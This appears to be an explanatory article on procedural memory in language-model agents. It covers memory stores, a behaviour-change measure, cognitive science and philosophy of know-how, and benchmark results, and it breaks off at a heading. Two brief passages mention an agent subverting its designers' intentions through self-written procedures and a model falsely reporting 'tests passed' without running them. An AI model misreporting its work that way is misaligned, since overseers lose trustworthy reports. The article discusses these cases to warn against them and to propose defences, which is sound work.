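# Procedural memory in language-model agents, and how to test whether behaviour has changed

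## What agents store and how it reaches their decisions

Procedural memory is memory for how to do something, as distinct from memory for facts and events. Psychologists use the term for human abilities such as typing or riding a bicycle. Researchers and software companies now also use it for the instructions, worked examples and programs that an AI agent keeps from past tasks and consults in later ones. In people, the term implies that the person can do the task, but an agent may not act differently because it has a note about a task, so it takes an experiment to find out whether the note changes its behaviour.

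### The agent, its weights and its context window

A language model takes in text and computes the probability of each word or word fragment that might come next. It produces a reply by drawing one fragment after another from these probabilities. The computation uses billions of numbers called weights, which are set during training. A company that deploys the model normally doesn't change them afterwards. The context window is the most text the model can take in at one call.

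An agent is a language model run in a loop. A program gives the model a task and a list of possible actions, such as opening a file or running a command. The model's output names an action, the program carries it out and adds the result to the context, and the model chooses again. The agent's policy gives the probability of each possible action in a given situation.

*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) calls language models "stateless", meaning that nothing persists in the model from one call to the next. Within a session, an agent seems to remember what it did ten steps ago only because the program resends the history with each call. When the session ends and the program drops that history, the weights are the same as before. An agent that needed an hour to find a fix on Monday is therefore just as likely to go wrong when it starts the same job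 on Tuesday. Keeping every past session in the context works only for a while, because the context window is limited. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, compares the window to human working memory for this reason.

### One lesson through the whole cycle

Builders work around the problem with a memory store, which keeps text, code or other data outside the model's weights, where the program can open it in later sessions. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) reports that recent surveys describe agent memory as a loop of writing, managing and reading. An invented example shows the steps.

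A team asks a coding agent to add a phone number to the customer record in its software. The agent edits the file that defines the record and runs the team's tests. Fourteen of them fail, which is the feedback. After another twenty steps working through error messages, the agent finds that the project generates some of its code from the definition file, so someone has to run a rebuild script whenever that file changes. It runs the script and the tests pass. The program can now save the whole session log to the store. It can also give the log to the model, ask for a lesson, and save the reply, such as "After editing a record definition, run the rebuild script before the tests."

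A week later, a colleague asks the agent to add a postcode to the supplier record. The context is empty and the model's weights have not changed. Before first calling the model, the program searches the store for entries that resemble the request, finds the lesson and pastes it into the prompt above the task. The agent edits the file, runs the rebuild script and then runs the tests, which pass on the first attempt. The program saves this run too.

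Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, give names to the two kinds of entry. Raw experience is the detailed trace of a run: observations, actions, intermediate states and rewards. In their definition it comes from successful runs only. Condensed experience is a summary, such as a rule of thumb or a causal lesson, that a system distils from successes and failures alike. They write the agent's behaviour as

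$$y = \pi_{\theta}\big([x;\, M^{\text{raw}}(x);\, M^{\text{cond}}(x)]\big)$$

where x is the new task, M(x) the entries that the program retrieves for it, θ the weights, π the policy and y the output. The square brackets mean only that the program joins the pieces into one input. Since θ is the same before and after the first task, everything that the agent gains from experience has to come in through M(x). If the search misses the rebuild lesson, the agent behaves as though the first session had never happened. If the lesson arrives and makes no difference to the model's choice of action, the result is the same. A store full of sound lessons is quite compatible with an unchanged policy.

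Much therefore depends on retrieval. A program can search memory by matching words, applying fixed rules, or comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed so that texts of similar meaning get similar lists. Sumers and colleagues describe how Generative Agents, a 2023 simulation whose characters each keep a stream of observations, combines three scores: how recent an event is, how important the model rates it, and how relevant it is to the current situation. None of these methods is guaranteed to find the right memory. For example, a request worded as "let suppliers tell us where they are" shares no obvious vocabulary with a lesson about record definitions.

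Some builders fill the store in advance and then freeze it, which Zhao and colleagues call the offline setting. The coding example uses the online setting, in which the store grows as the agent works.

### The forms of storage

The rebuild lesson could take at least six forms, and a good deal depends on when each one reaches the model.

The simplest thing an agent can store is the full record of a run. The program fetches it when a new task looks similar, and the model can copy or adapt the earlier steps. The record keeps details that a summary could lose, but a log of forty steps takes up a lot of the context window, even when only two of them mattered.

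Written lessons are shorter. In Reflexion (2023), the model comments on its own failed attempt, and the program adds the comment to the context of later attempts. Sumers and colleagues quote one such lesson, "there is no dishwasher in kitchen". Other systems work from many runs at once. *TalentRL* (2026) lists ExpeL, which draws insights from a set of runs, and AutoGuide, whose guidelines each state when they apply. The program normally inserts such lessons at the start of a task.

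A workflow is an ordered list of steps from which the builder or the model has removed task-specific details, such as "edit the relevant record's definition, rebuild, test, submit". Agent Workflow Memory creates workflows from past runs, and MemP stores both detailed steps and higher-level scripts. The program retrieves a workflow before the task starts, but the agent has to keep using it throughout. *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) points out that an agent can have trouble matching the retrieved workflow to its current point in the task, and then it skips intermediate steps.

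Skills are packages of instructions, often with code. A common format is a folder with an instruction file named SKILL.md and any scripts that go with it. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025), a survey, describes the usual arrangement as progressive loading, in which the context at first holds little more than each skill's name and description, and the full instructions are added only when a task calls for them. Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, stores programs it has written and searches them for a fitting one when it has a new goal. Unlike text instructions, code can prevent an agent from skipping a step. In the coding example, the agent could still forget to run a script that edits, rebuilds and tests in sequence, but it couldn't skip the rebuild if it ran the script.

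Standing instructions go into the system prompt, the text that the program places at the start of every session. An instruction such as "Always rebuild before testing" would reach the model at every call, without depending on a search to find it. But it would also take up space when it is irrelevant, such as when the agent is correcting a spelling mistake on a web page, and a bad instruction can harm the agent's work on any task.

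Finally, builders can change the weights. Fine-tuning resumes the model's training, for example on logs of successful runs. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of actions that led to reward. Either way, there is no entry to retrieve, because the altered weights take part in every computation. Nobody can open and correct a few million altered weights as they could a text file. Sumers and colleagues describe fine-tuning as costly, so studies run it on a schedule. An agent named XTX, for example, periodically retrains a small model on the highest-scoring runs in its store. *TalentRL* mentions an intermediate form, SoftSkill, which encodes procedures as continuous numerical representations instead of words.

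### Knowing that and knowing how

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in 1949 that knowing how to do something is more than applying known truths. Studies of people with amnesia, above all H.M. (1926–2008), gave experimental support to a similar distinction in memory. In 1953, a surgeon removed large parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides of H.M.'s brain to relieve his epilepsy. Researchers studied him for the next five decades, as Squire (2009) recounts in *The Legacy of Patient H.M. for Neuroscience*. His intellect was intact, and he could hold information in mind for about 30 seconds, according to AAAS's *The Nature of Amnesia*, but he could not turn it into lasting memory.

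In 1962 the psychologist Brenda Milner reported that H.M. had improved with practice at mirror drawing, in which he traced the outline of a star while seeing it only in a mirror. He made fewer errors over three days, although on each day he had no memory of having done the task before. Squire and Wixted (2011) write in *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Human Memory Since H.M* that for some time researchers considered motor skill a special case and thought all other memory was of a single kind.

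Neal Cohen and Larry Squire contradicted that view in 1980 with a task that was not about movement. *Procedural Learning and Memory Rehabilitation in Korsakoff's Syndrome*, a later review, describes the design. Eight patients with amnesia and six controls read aloud from cards that each showed three nouns in mirror writing. They completed five blocks of ten cards on each of three consecutive days, and one more block 13 weeks later. Half of the items were repeated throughout the experiment and the other half were not. Everyone got faster on both halves, and faster still on the repeated words. Remembering earlier words could not have helped with the unrepeated ones, so the gain there must have come from greater skill at reading mirrored text. Squire and Wixted report that the patients acquired this skill at a normal rate despite poor memory for the task and the words.

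The present terms came from such results. Declarative memory allows conscious recollection of facts and events. Procedural memory covers skills and habits. It belongs to a family of abilities that are seen in performance and do not require awareness, according to the definition cited in *Procedural Learning in Individuals with Amnestic Mild Cognitive Impairment and Alzheimer's Dementia*.

Stanley and Krakauer (2013), in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*, dispute that the amnesia studies separate skill from knowledge of facts. They point out that H.M. received verbal instructions every time he did the task. They also cite a study in which patients with amnesia practised with unfamiliar tools. The patients' movements improved across days, but only when someone explained the tool and its use again each day. Stanley and Krakauer argue that practice without factual memory improves precision,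 which they call motor acuity, but that a skill also requires knowledge of what to do.

The objection applies to agents more directly than the original finding does. A text memory store leaves the model's weights unchanged and supplies the instructions afresh each session, much as the experimenter did for H.M. Unlike H.M., who improved without remembering the practice, an agent may have a record of practice without performing any better, so someone has to check its performance.

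### How the agent literature took over the terms

The vocabulary came to agent research through older AI research. ACT-R, the psychologist John Anderson's theory of cognition, separates declarative memory from procedural memory, which consists of production rules that each pair a condition with an action. *SoK* (2026), a review of agent skills, takes its notion of procedural memory from ACT-R. In 1972, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon gave the example of a thermostat rule that turns on the furnace if the temperature is below 70 degrees and the furnace is off. Soar, a long-lived software architecture in the same tradition, checks the conditions of its rules against the current situation in every cycle, applies the rule that matches best, and can also write new rules for itself. Soar's rules are therefore part of how it selects actions, whereas a sentence in a text file affects an agent's actions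 only when the program retrieves it and the model acts on it.

Sumers and colleagues adapted the scheme to language models in a 2023 framework called CoALA, which much later work cites. It has four kinds of memory. In an example from *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, an agent handles product returns. Its working memory holds the request in progress, its episodic memory the record of earlier requests, its semantic memory the returns policy, and its procedural memory the script for processing a return. CoALA defines procedural memory fairly strictly, as the model's weights and the agent's code. Voyager's stored programs and changes to the prompt templates that the code uses count as procedural, while Reflexion's written lessons count as semantic. Sumers and colleagues also warn that writing to procedural memory is much riskier than writing to the other kinds, since it can introduce bugs or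 let an agent subvert its designers' intentions.

Later papers use "procedural memory" more loosely. *TalentRL* classes Reflexion's lessons as procedural, whereas CoALA classed them as semantic. *Procedural Memory for Language Agents* (2026) counts motor skills, tool routines, control policies, production rules and goal decomposition as procedural, but limits its own discussion to the structure of tasks. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) describes procedural memory simply as "How to act." *SoK* treats skills as an agent's procedural memory, while *Demystifying Agent Skills* compares the two as separate things. The line about the rebuild script could count as procedural memory or not, depending on the paper, and the label does not affect what the agent does next.

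Products have adopted the looser sense. Microsoft's *Making agent memory more reliable, transparent, and production-ready* (2026) announced a procedural memory option for Foundry Agent Service, its platform for running agents. The service extracts items from past runs, each with a "when to use" part and a "what to do" part, and places the relevant ones in the context when a similar task comes up. Microsoft reports a gain of about 5% in its own tests. The two parts resemble the condition and action of a production rule, but here a language model has to read the condition and comply. In teaching material for LangGraph, a software library for building agents, the term refers to the system prompt. The example is an email assistant whose instructions are kept in a long-term store. When a user comments on a finished run, "Always sign your emails John Doe", a second model call identifies which of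 four stored prompts the comment concerns and rewrites it. The assistant then signs its next email that way.

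## When stored experience counts as a learned procedure

The email assistant that began signing as John Doe visibly changed its behaviour, but most updates are harder to judge because agents choose their actions probabilistically. An agent that ran the tests in one session out of five before a useless update will still run them in one out of five afterwards. An observer who happens to see a session in which it runs them may credit the update. Judging an update therefore requires comparing the probability of the action before and after it.

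### A measure of behaviour change

Write the policy as

$$\pi_{\theta}(a \mid s, C)$$

which is the probability that the agent takes action a in situation s when its context is C. The weights θ stay the same throughout. The program builds C from the task, the history of the session and the entries it retrieves from the memory store, so an update to the store can reach the policy only through C. If the context after the update is word for word what it was before, the probabilities are the same too.

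Suppose a coding agent once published a faulty release because it had not run the tests, and the program now adds an entry about the failure. Four things could change as a result. The record changes as soon as the program saves the file. What the program retrieves may also change, and someone can check this in a log of the prompts. The agent may act differently when somebody reminds it, for example with a request that ends "and remember what went wrong last time". Finally, and this is the change builders usually want, the agent may act differently unprompted in a new case, such as when a colleague asks it to publish a different product and mentions neither tests nor the earlier failure.

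None of these changes guarantees the next. For example, an agent may run the tests after a reminder and skip them otherwise. An identical context before and after the update rules out a change in behaviour, but a different context doesn't establish one.

The size of the change is the distance between the two sets of action probabilities:

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{a}\left|\,\pi_{\theta}(a \mid s, C_{\text{after}}) - \pi_{\theta}(a \mid s, C_{\text{before}})\,\right|$$

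Statisticians call this the total variation distance. It is 0 if the update made no difference and 1 if the agent now does only things it never did before. When there are only two possible outcomes, it equals the difference between the percentage of runs that produce one of them before the update and the percentage after. A tester estimates it by running the agent many times from the same starting point and counting how often each outcome occurs.

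Adding almost any text to a prompt, even unrelated text, can shift a model's choices a little. The tester therefore also needs to measure the distance that a placebo memory produces, where the placebo is an unrelated entry of the same length and format. In an invented example, an agent is tested 100 times under each of four conditions, always with the same request to publish a release. At baseline, its store holds a plain record of the earlier failure.

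| Change to the memory store | Runs with tests before the release | Distance from the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 of 100 | 0 |
| Tag "critical lesson" on the failure record | 22 of 100 | 0.02 |
| Placebo entry about naming image files | 23 of 100 | 0.03 |
| "Before publishing a release, run the full test suite" | 85 of 100 | 0.65 |

The tag changed the policy less than a note about image files did. Neither shift is strong evidence of a change, because two batches of 100 runs with identical memory would differ by four or five runs on average by chance. Someone reading the store would see a failure marked as a critical lesson and might well conclude that the agent had learned from it, but the builders had only labelled the record. The instruction names a trigger (publishing a release) and an action (running the test suite). Chance does not plausibly explain the rise from 20 to 85 in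 that condition, so the update revised the policy.

D does not show the direction of a change, so a note that stopped the agent from ever running tests would score 0.20 and look like a moderate success to anyone who read only the distance. The tester also has to decide what counts as the same action. If running the tests with a different display option counts as a new action, trivial differences will make D large. The example avoids this problem by classifying each whole run according to whether it included tests before the release.

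### Labels that work through retrieval

The tag may not always be inert. Some programs, such as Generative Agents, rank memories by importance as well as relevance, so a "critical" tag could add to the context an entry that the search would otherwise have left out. The tag would then change the agent's actions by changing C.

How much it changes them is a matter of simple arithmetic. Let r be the probability that the program retrieves the entry, p₁ the probability that the agent runs the tests with the entry in its context, and p₀ the probability without it. Overall, the agent runs the tests with probability

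$$P = r\,p_1 + (1-r)\,p_0$$

If the label raises r to r′ and has no other effect, P rises by (r′ − r)(p₁ − p₀). In another invented example, the tag raises retrieval from 10% to 90% of releases, and p₀ is 0.20. If the entry only describes the failure and p₁ is 0.25, P rises by 0.04. If the entry is the instruction from the table and p₁ is 0.85, P rises by 0.52, although the retrieval log would show the same increase in both cases.

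So the objection holds when the search uses the label, the entry was previously missing from many contexts, and the entry contains something that the model will act on. It fails when the program compares only the wording of entries, or when the entry was already in every prompt. A label can also make retrieval worse. If the program has room for only five entries, promoting one pushes out another that may have been more useful. The label may also affect the model directly, because it often becomes part of the text that the model reads. "Applies to version 3 only" gives a model information to reason with, whereas "critical" mostly doesn't. Reasoning about the label can't settle any of this, so the tester has to count actions.

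*Acquisition of Cognitive Skill* (Anderson, 1982) describes a model of human learning in which a person who finds that a stored fact is wrong can tag it as faulty and then disregard it. Anderson gives the example of a gullible child who hears that whatever one wants, one may assume has already happened. A child who stored this as a fact would soon notice contradictions, tag it as a lie and carry on as before. But if the same sentence were built into the child's procedures, the child would stop making any effort, because every goal would seem already achieved. Anderson adds that a faulty procedure is much harder to correct than a faulty fact.

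In his simulation of students doing geometry proofs, a tag affects behaviour because a rule checks for it. One rule marks each theorem or definition as "tried" after using it, and another abandons the search when no untried one is left. A language-model agent has no such rule unless its builders write one into the program, such as a filter that drops every entry tagged as disproved. Otherwise, the builders depend on the model to take the tag into account.

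### Anderson and the strict view

Anderson's point about faulty procedures is part of a larger claim that people first learn facts about a skill and acquire the skill itself only with practice. In his ACT system, a forerunner of ACT-R, production rules control behaviour and facts are data that the rules use. A beginner has no rules for the new task and instead uses general ones, such as a rule for working through a list of methods, to retrieve memorised instructions and carry them out step by step. Anderson watched three high-school students read a textbook passage on two-column proofs, in which each line of a proof needs a stated reason. The passage listed the acceptable kinds of reason but gave no procedure for finding one. All three students still had some success with the first exercise.

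Working this way is slow and fills up working memory, which is why beginners often repeat the instructions to themselves. Practice leads to what Anderson calls knowledge compilation, which has two parts. Composition merges rules that regularly follow one another, and proceduralization writes the facts into the rule so the person no longer has to recall them.

Dialling a telephone number illustrates both composition and proceduralization. At first a person holds Mary's number, 432-2815, in mind and uses one rule to dial the first digit and another to dial whichever digit comes next. Composition combines these into a rule for dialling two digits in a row. Proceduralization then replaces "the first digit" and "the next digit" with 4 and 3. Further rounds produce a single rule: if the goal is to dial Mary's number, dial 432-2815. Using this rule doesn't require recalling the number, but it works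 only for Mary's number, whereas the original rules worked for any number. Anderson mentions that some people can no longer state a number they dial often and can retrieve it only by dialling.

Compilation also shows in performance. One student searched long and haltingly, going back to the wording of a theorem on congruent triangles, before he saw that it applied to his problem. After four more problems, he named the theorem almost at once and no longer recited it. In *The Role of Examples and Rules* (Anderson, Fincham and Douglass, 1997), participants memorised eight examples, each of a different rule, and practised applying the rules over four or five days. The rules worked in both directions, but participants gradually became better at using them in the direction they had practised. We would expect this from compilation, because a production rule runs only from its condition to its action,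 while a person can use a remembered fact in either direction.

The strict view extends Anderson's account of people to agents, a step he did not take himself. It holds that stored experience becomes a procedure only when it affects action without being read back. An agent with a note about testing is like the geometry student on the first exercise. The note supplies the facts, and the model's general ability to follow written instructions turns them into action. The student moves past this stage, but the agent has to read as much for its thousandth release as for its first. If someone deletes the note, the count drops from 85 back to about 20, so on the strict view the agent has learned nothing about releases.

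Some recent work on agents tends toward this view. *Neural Procedural Memory* describes text guidelines in the context as an approximation to procedural memory, criticises their "text-action disconnect", and proposes storing experience in the model's internal activations instead. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026) takes a more favourable view of stored skills, claiming that an agent facing a familiar problem retrieves the skill and executes it directly, without slow reasoning. This is close to Anderson's description of compiled rules. The claim is fair for a script once it is running, but the model still has to process a skill written in prose as it does any other text.

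*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines procedural memory as skills and action patterns that "have been automatized", but gives as an example a written sequence for deploying code that begins with running the tests. By the strict standard, that sequence is a procedure only if the agent follows it when it is absent from the prompt. The guide also counts a model's weights as procedural memory, which fits both its definition and the strict standard.

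### Ryle, and Stanley and Williamson

Philosophers have argued for decades about a closely related question, whether any amount of factual knowledge could add up to knowing how to do something. Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, argues that it could not. He observes that many people use concepts competently without being able to state the rules for them, just as residents can find their way around a parish they couldn't map. His best-known argument is a regress, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* reconstructs in several ways. Suppose that nobody could act intelligently without first considering a proposition about what to do. People can consider a proposition well or badly, so they would have to consider another proposition first, and so on without end, and would never act.

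An earlier version, from 1946, fits agents better. A student understands an argument's premises and its conclusion but doesn't see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds the statement that if the premises are true, so is the conclusion. The student accepts this too, and still doesn't see it. More statements of the same kind won't help, because the student lacks the ability to apply them. Builders of agents can end up in the teacher's position. If an agent ignores its note about testing, somebody may add a second note telling it to consult its notes before each release, and the agent may ignore that one as well. At some point the model has to act on what it has read without the help of more text.

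The regress argument may prove less than Ryle wanted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a reply by Carl Ginet, who pointed out that people routinely act on facts without considering them. Someone leaving a room turns the knob and pushes, acting on the knowledge that this opens the door without needing to think about it. The regress doesn't start if knowledge of facts can guide action this directly.

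Stanley and Williamson (2001), in *Knowing How*, go further and argue that knowing how is a species of knowing that. According to Rusu (2025), in *Practical Modes of Presentation*, they first say that a person knows how to do something if, for some relevant way of doing it, the person knows that it is a way to do it. This condition seems too easy to satisfy. Suppose an instructor points to a swimmer and truthfully tells a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The beginner believes it and so knows of a way to swim, but may still be unable to swim.

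Stanley and Williamson respond that the beginner must know the way under a "practical mode of presentation", which roughly means thinking of it as someone who is to do it would, not just watch it. Critics find the notion obscure, or suspect that it assumes the know-how it was meant to explain. Noë (2005), in *Against intellectualism*, replies that Stanley and Williamson give no reason to take their proposal seriously. Carlotta Pavese has tried to clarify the notion by comparing it to a computer program, which breaks a task into operations the system can already execute.

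Her comparison helps with stored notes. "Be more careful with releases" may be good advice, but it contains no operation the agent could carry out. The instruction in the table does contain one, and it was also the entry that changed the policy. On this version of intellectualism, the view that knowing how is knowledge of facts, the agent's grasp of releases could still count as knowing how even though it takes the form of a sentence. It is less clear that the agent knows what the sentence says. Stanley and Williamson were concerned with what a person knows, and text that a program pastes in for one session and then removes is at best a borderline case of knowledge.

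### Reliable action as the standard

Ryle's positive account of knowing how fits the functional view better than the strict view, although his regress argument seems to support the strict one. On the usual reading, which some scholars dispute, he takes knowing how to be an ability, or a set of dispositions to act skilfully. This leaves open what produces the disposition. If an agent reliably runs the tests before a release, it has the disposition, whether the cause is in its weights or in a text file. On the functional view, a procedure is whatever makes the agent act reliably under the right conditions, so the agent with the note has one as long as the note keeps appearing in its context.

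Surveys of agent memory often define procedural memory by its intended function, without requiring that an entry perform it. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* doesn't tie procedural memory to any one form of storage, and allows that it may come from past runs, training or other agents. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) applies the term to verbal feedback, saved runs, manuals, workflows and executable skills, all of them experience converted into something that can guide later decisions. Under these definitions, the "critical lesson" in the table can count as procedural memory because it was meant to guide later decisions, even if it failed to do so.

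Definitions based on purpose do not produce agreement either. *Procedural Graphs* (2026) places Reflexion under episodic memory, while other papers class its lessons as semantic or procedural. The functional view can avoid this dispute only if its supporters measure the agent's behaviour.

The measurement also has to include the search for the instruction. Suppose that the agent runs the tests 85% of the time when the instruction is in its context and 20% of the time when it isn't. If the program finds the instruction for 60% of releases, the rate users get is 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.20, or 59%, rather than 85%.

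High reliability might not be enough either. The philosopher Katherine Hawley imagined Susie, who wants to annoy Joe and believes that smoking will do it. Joe doesn't mind smoke, but whenever Susie smokes she taps on the packet without noticing, and the tapping annoys him. She reliably annoys Joe, yet it seems wrong to say that she knows how to. Similarly, if a clumsily worded note made an agent run the whole test suite before every action, even correcting a spelling mistake, the agent would score 100 out of 100 on releases without having learned anything about them. A tester can catch this by measuring D in situations where the procedure does not apply, where it should be close to zero. It also helps to check what the agent does when the tests fail, since running them and then publishing anyway would show little skill.

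### Explicit goals and prerequisites

*Procedural Memory for Language Agents*, a perspective article, emphasizes the structure of stored knowledge. It defines procedural memory as covering action sequences, how a task is divided into parts, prerequisites, ordering, and when to stop. It accepts that such knowledge can exist in weights or in templates drawn from experience. Its central claim is that agents do better on long tasks if at least some of this knowledge is explicit, so that people and programs can inspect, retrieve and change it.

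A model may have plenty of facts about a diamond pickaxe in Minecraft and still propose to "smelt diamond", which the game doesn't allow. The proposed remedy is a Goal-Oriented Graph, in which each node is a goal and the links show which goals must be met first. A diamond axe requires diamonds and sticks, diamonds require an iron pickaxe, the pickaxe requires iron ingots, and the ingots require ore, a furnace and fuel. When a task arrives, the program finds the relevant part of the graph, converts it into ordinary language and adds it to the model's context.

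By the strict standard, this is another note. The perspective also describes a stronger arrangement, in which the program checks every proposed action against the graph and rejects those that come too early. With this check in the release example, no untested release would go out, even if the model still tried to skip the tests in 80 runs of 100. The check would greatly change the system's behaviour without changing the model's choices. Anyone who reports D should therefore specify whether it counts the actions the model proposes or those the program carries out.

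The evidence comes from one study in Minecraft, with 66 tasks at seven levels of difficulty and 30 runs of each task. On the two hardest levels, gold and diamond crafting, an agent that used the graph with the model Llama 3.2-Vision succeeded in 72.3% and 66.1% of runs, respectively. No comparison method exceeded 7.5% on gold or 11.5% on diamond. With Gemma 3, the agent succeeded about as often on gold (72.2%) but in only 31.7% of runs on diamond. These are large effects, though both models are old by now. More important for the question of learning, a language model built the graph from 514 wiki pages and 859 recipe files, and the graph did not change with the agent's experience. The perspective lists this among its limits. The study is good evidence that an explicit procedure can guide action, but it did not test whether an agent can acquire one through practice.

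Explicit structure also has a characteristic failure, because the program relies on the model to judge whether a prerequisite has been met. If the model marks "tests passed" without running the tests, the trace through the graph will still look orderly to an auditor. The perspective calls this the most dangerous runtime failure and recommends using evidence from the environment, such as the test program's output, instead of relying on the model's report. The perspective's graphs also cannot contain loops, which is awkward for software, where people debug, fix and retest until everything works.

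On this account, an agent that needs a note in its context to act well is not defective, because one requirement is text that people can open and correct. But the note must state which steps depend on which. A full log of one successful release is not enough, because an agent that has completed a task once may not be able to complete a similar new one unless it works out these dependencies. "Run the tests before publishing" at least states one of them.

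### Where the agent ends

Much of the disagreement over this agent is about what to count as the agent. If the agent is the model alone, nothing in it has changed, and the strict verdict follows almost by definition. If it also includes the store and the search program, the agent acts differently after the update, and deleting the note removes part of it. On this second view, the drop from 85 to 20 doesn't show that the agent never had the ability, just as H.M.'s loss of memory after his operation doesn't show that he could never form lasting memories.

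A supporter of the strict view could answer that a real skill doesn't transfer so easily. Ryle wrote that "Truths can be imparted, procedures can only be inculcated", and anyone can pass the note about testing to another agent in a second. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* counts the same portability as an advantage of stored skills. Ryle's contrast is a weak argument about machines, because a company can copy fine-tuned weights about as quickly as a text file if the other agent runs the same model.

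## Comparisons of agents with and without stored procedures

The most common way to test whether a memory store helps an agent is to run the agent on the same tasks with and without the store and compare success rates. Success rate is a cruder measure than D, since an agent can change its actions substantially and still fail just as often. But builders want agents to succeed, and a large gain on held-out tasks, which were not used to build the memory, is hard to explain unless the memory affected the agent's decisions.

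### The first systems

One of the main tests in Reflexion (2023) used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household jobs such as heating an egg and putting it on a table. The agent repeatedly attempted 134 tasks, with its comments on earlier failures in the context, and eventually completed 130. An agent that retried without these comments stopped improving sooner. The comments evidently helped, but each retry took place in the same room with the objects in the same places, so a comment that recorded where the egg was could have been enough.

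Voyager (2023) stored working programs in a library. In Minecraft, it found 3.3 times as many distinct items as the best earlier agent. When its developers removed the library, its progress levelled off in the later stages of the game. The agent also completed new tasks in a new world, starting with an empty inventory, and the library improved the results of a different agent, AutoGPT. The programs must therefore contain more than the locations of things in the original world.

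ExpeL (2023) separated practice from testing. The agent worked through a set of training tasks and retried the ones it failed. The model then compared successful and failed runs and wrote general insights, which the program later supplied to the agent together with logs of similar successful runs. With one attempt at each held-out ALFWorld task, the agent completed 59%, compared with 40% for an agent without memory. Agent Workflow Memory (2024) applied a similar method to websites. On WebArena, a set of working copies of sites such as a shop and a discussion forum, its agent completed 35.5% of tasks, compared with 23.5% for a comparable agent without workflows.

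### Building, retrieving and revising procedures

These systems differ in what they store, how they search it and which model they use, so their results can't show which choice mattered. Fang, Liang and colleagues (2025) varied these choices one at a time in *Memp*.

Memp first builds an entry from each finished run and its score. The entry can be the full log, which Fang and colleagues call a trajectory, or a script, in which the model has summarised the log as general steps. It can also be both together. When a new task arrives, the program computes an embedding φ of its description and fetches the entry from the most similar earlier task:

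$$m_{\text{retrieved}} = \arg\max_{m_i} \frac{\phi(t_{\text{new}})\cdot\phi(t_i)}{\lVert\phi(t_{\text{new}})\rVert\,\lVert\phi(t_i)\rVert}$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Another search method compares keywords that a model extracts from the two tasks.

On the ALFWorld test set, every form of memory helped all three models:

| Model | No memory | Script | Full log | Both |
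|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42.1% | 56.4% | 74.3% | 77.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35.0% | 53.6% | 71.8% | 74.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 41.3% | 61.9% | 69.6% | 77.2% |

With both forms in its context, GPT-4o also averaged 15 steps per task instead of 24. In one example, the memory gave the approximate location of an egg and the order of actions for heating it, which saved the agent nine steps.

With each of the three models Fang and colleagues tested, full logs scored higher than scripts on the test set. Scripts also scored lower on the test set than on the development set, while full logs scored higher. These results suggest the opposite of the paper's conclusion that scripts generalise better to new tasks and that full logs suit tasks close to the old ones. At least for these models, the details that a script leaves out seem to have been useful enough to justify the extra length.

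Results were more mixed on TravelPlanner, in which the agent plans a trip. One score measures whether the plan makes common sense, and another whether it meets the hard constraints in the request, such as a budget. With both forms of memory, GPT-4o's common-sense score rose from 71.9 to 79.9, but its hard-constraint score fell from 12.9 to 9.8. Claude's hard-constraint score also fell, from 33.1 to 30.1, and only Qwen's rose, from 7.3 to 14.2. One possible explanation is that old plans show the model what a travel plan usually looks like but don't include the new customer's budget, and may draw the model's attention away from it.

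Most of these entries came from reference solutions in the training set, so the comparison tests how well agents use good procedures more than how well they acquire them. Another experiment let the store grow during the test. After each group of tasks, the program updated the store in one of three ways: it added every run, added only the successful runs, or had the model use a failed run to rewrite the retrieved entry that had led to the failure. Performance improved from group to group with all three methods. By the last group, rewriting scored 0.7 points higher than the next-best method and took 14 fewer steps. However, rewriting relied on the benchmark to identify failed runs, and an agent working in a company often has no such information.

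Fang and colleagues also gave entries built with GPT-4o to Qwen2.5-14B, a much smaller model. It completed 5% more of the TravelPlanner tasks and took 1.6 fewer steps on average, with similar gains on ALFWorld. An agent can therefore benefit from experience it never had, so a gain from memory is not in itself evidence that the agent learned from practice. Retrieving more entries per task helped GPT-4o up to a point, but then performance declined, probably because the extra entries added length and were less relevant.

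Mi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ProcMEM*, object that an agent with a stored log has to work out afresh what to do with it. Their system stores skills, each a triple

$$\omega = \langle \mathcal{I}_\omega,\ \pi_\omega,\ \beta_\omega \rangle$$

where I is the condition for starting the skill, π the steps to carry out and β the condition for stopping. One of their examples applies when a task begins and the agent has no feedback yet. It tells the agent to set out the possible answers and then take the action that would rule out most of them, and it ends once the result of that action is in. Mi and colleagues call such skills executable, although they are written in ordinary language.

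The system is more distinctive in how it decides whether to keep a revised skill. After a batch of runs, a model writes suggestions for changing the skill's start, steps or end, merges the ones that recur, and drafts a new version. A filter called the PPO Gate, after a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, then goes back over the recorded runs and computes for each action

$$\rho = \frac{\pi_{\theta}(a \mid s, C_{\text{new}})}{\pi_{\theta}(a \mid s, C_{\text{old}})}$$

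The ratio divides the probability that the model would have taken the same action with the new skill in its context by the probability with the old one. The new version scores well if actions that preceded good results become more likely and those that preceded bad results become less likely. The gate limits how much any one large shift can add to a version's score, and the program admits only the best candidate that passes.

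Before an entry goes into the store, the gate checks for a shift in the probabilities of actions, which is the kind of change D measures. Few other memory systems do this. A revision that only reworded the old skill would give ratios close to 1 and gain almost nothing. The check uses only actions from earlier runs, so if a new skill recommends something the agent has never tried, the records contain no outcome for it.

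Mi and colleagues report that agents reused these skills more often than the entries of competing systems, performed better, and used a much smaller store. They found this on tasks like those used for learning, on different tasks, and when a different agent used the skills. When they removed the written suggestions or the gate, the skills were worse. The results on different tasks and agents are more informative, since a skill that contained only the answer to an old task would not help there.

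### Procedures without text

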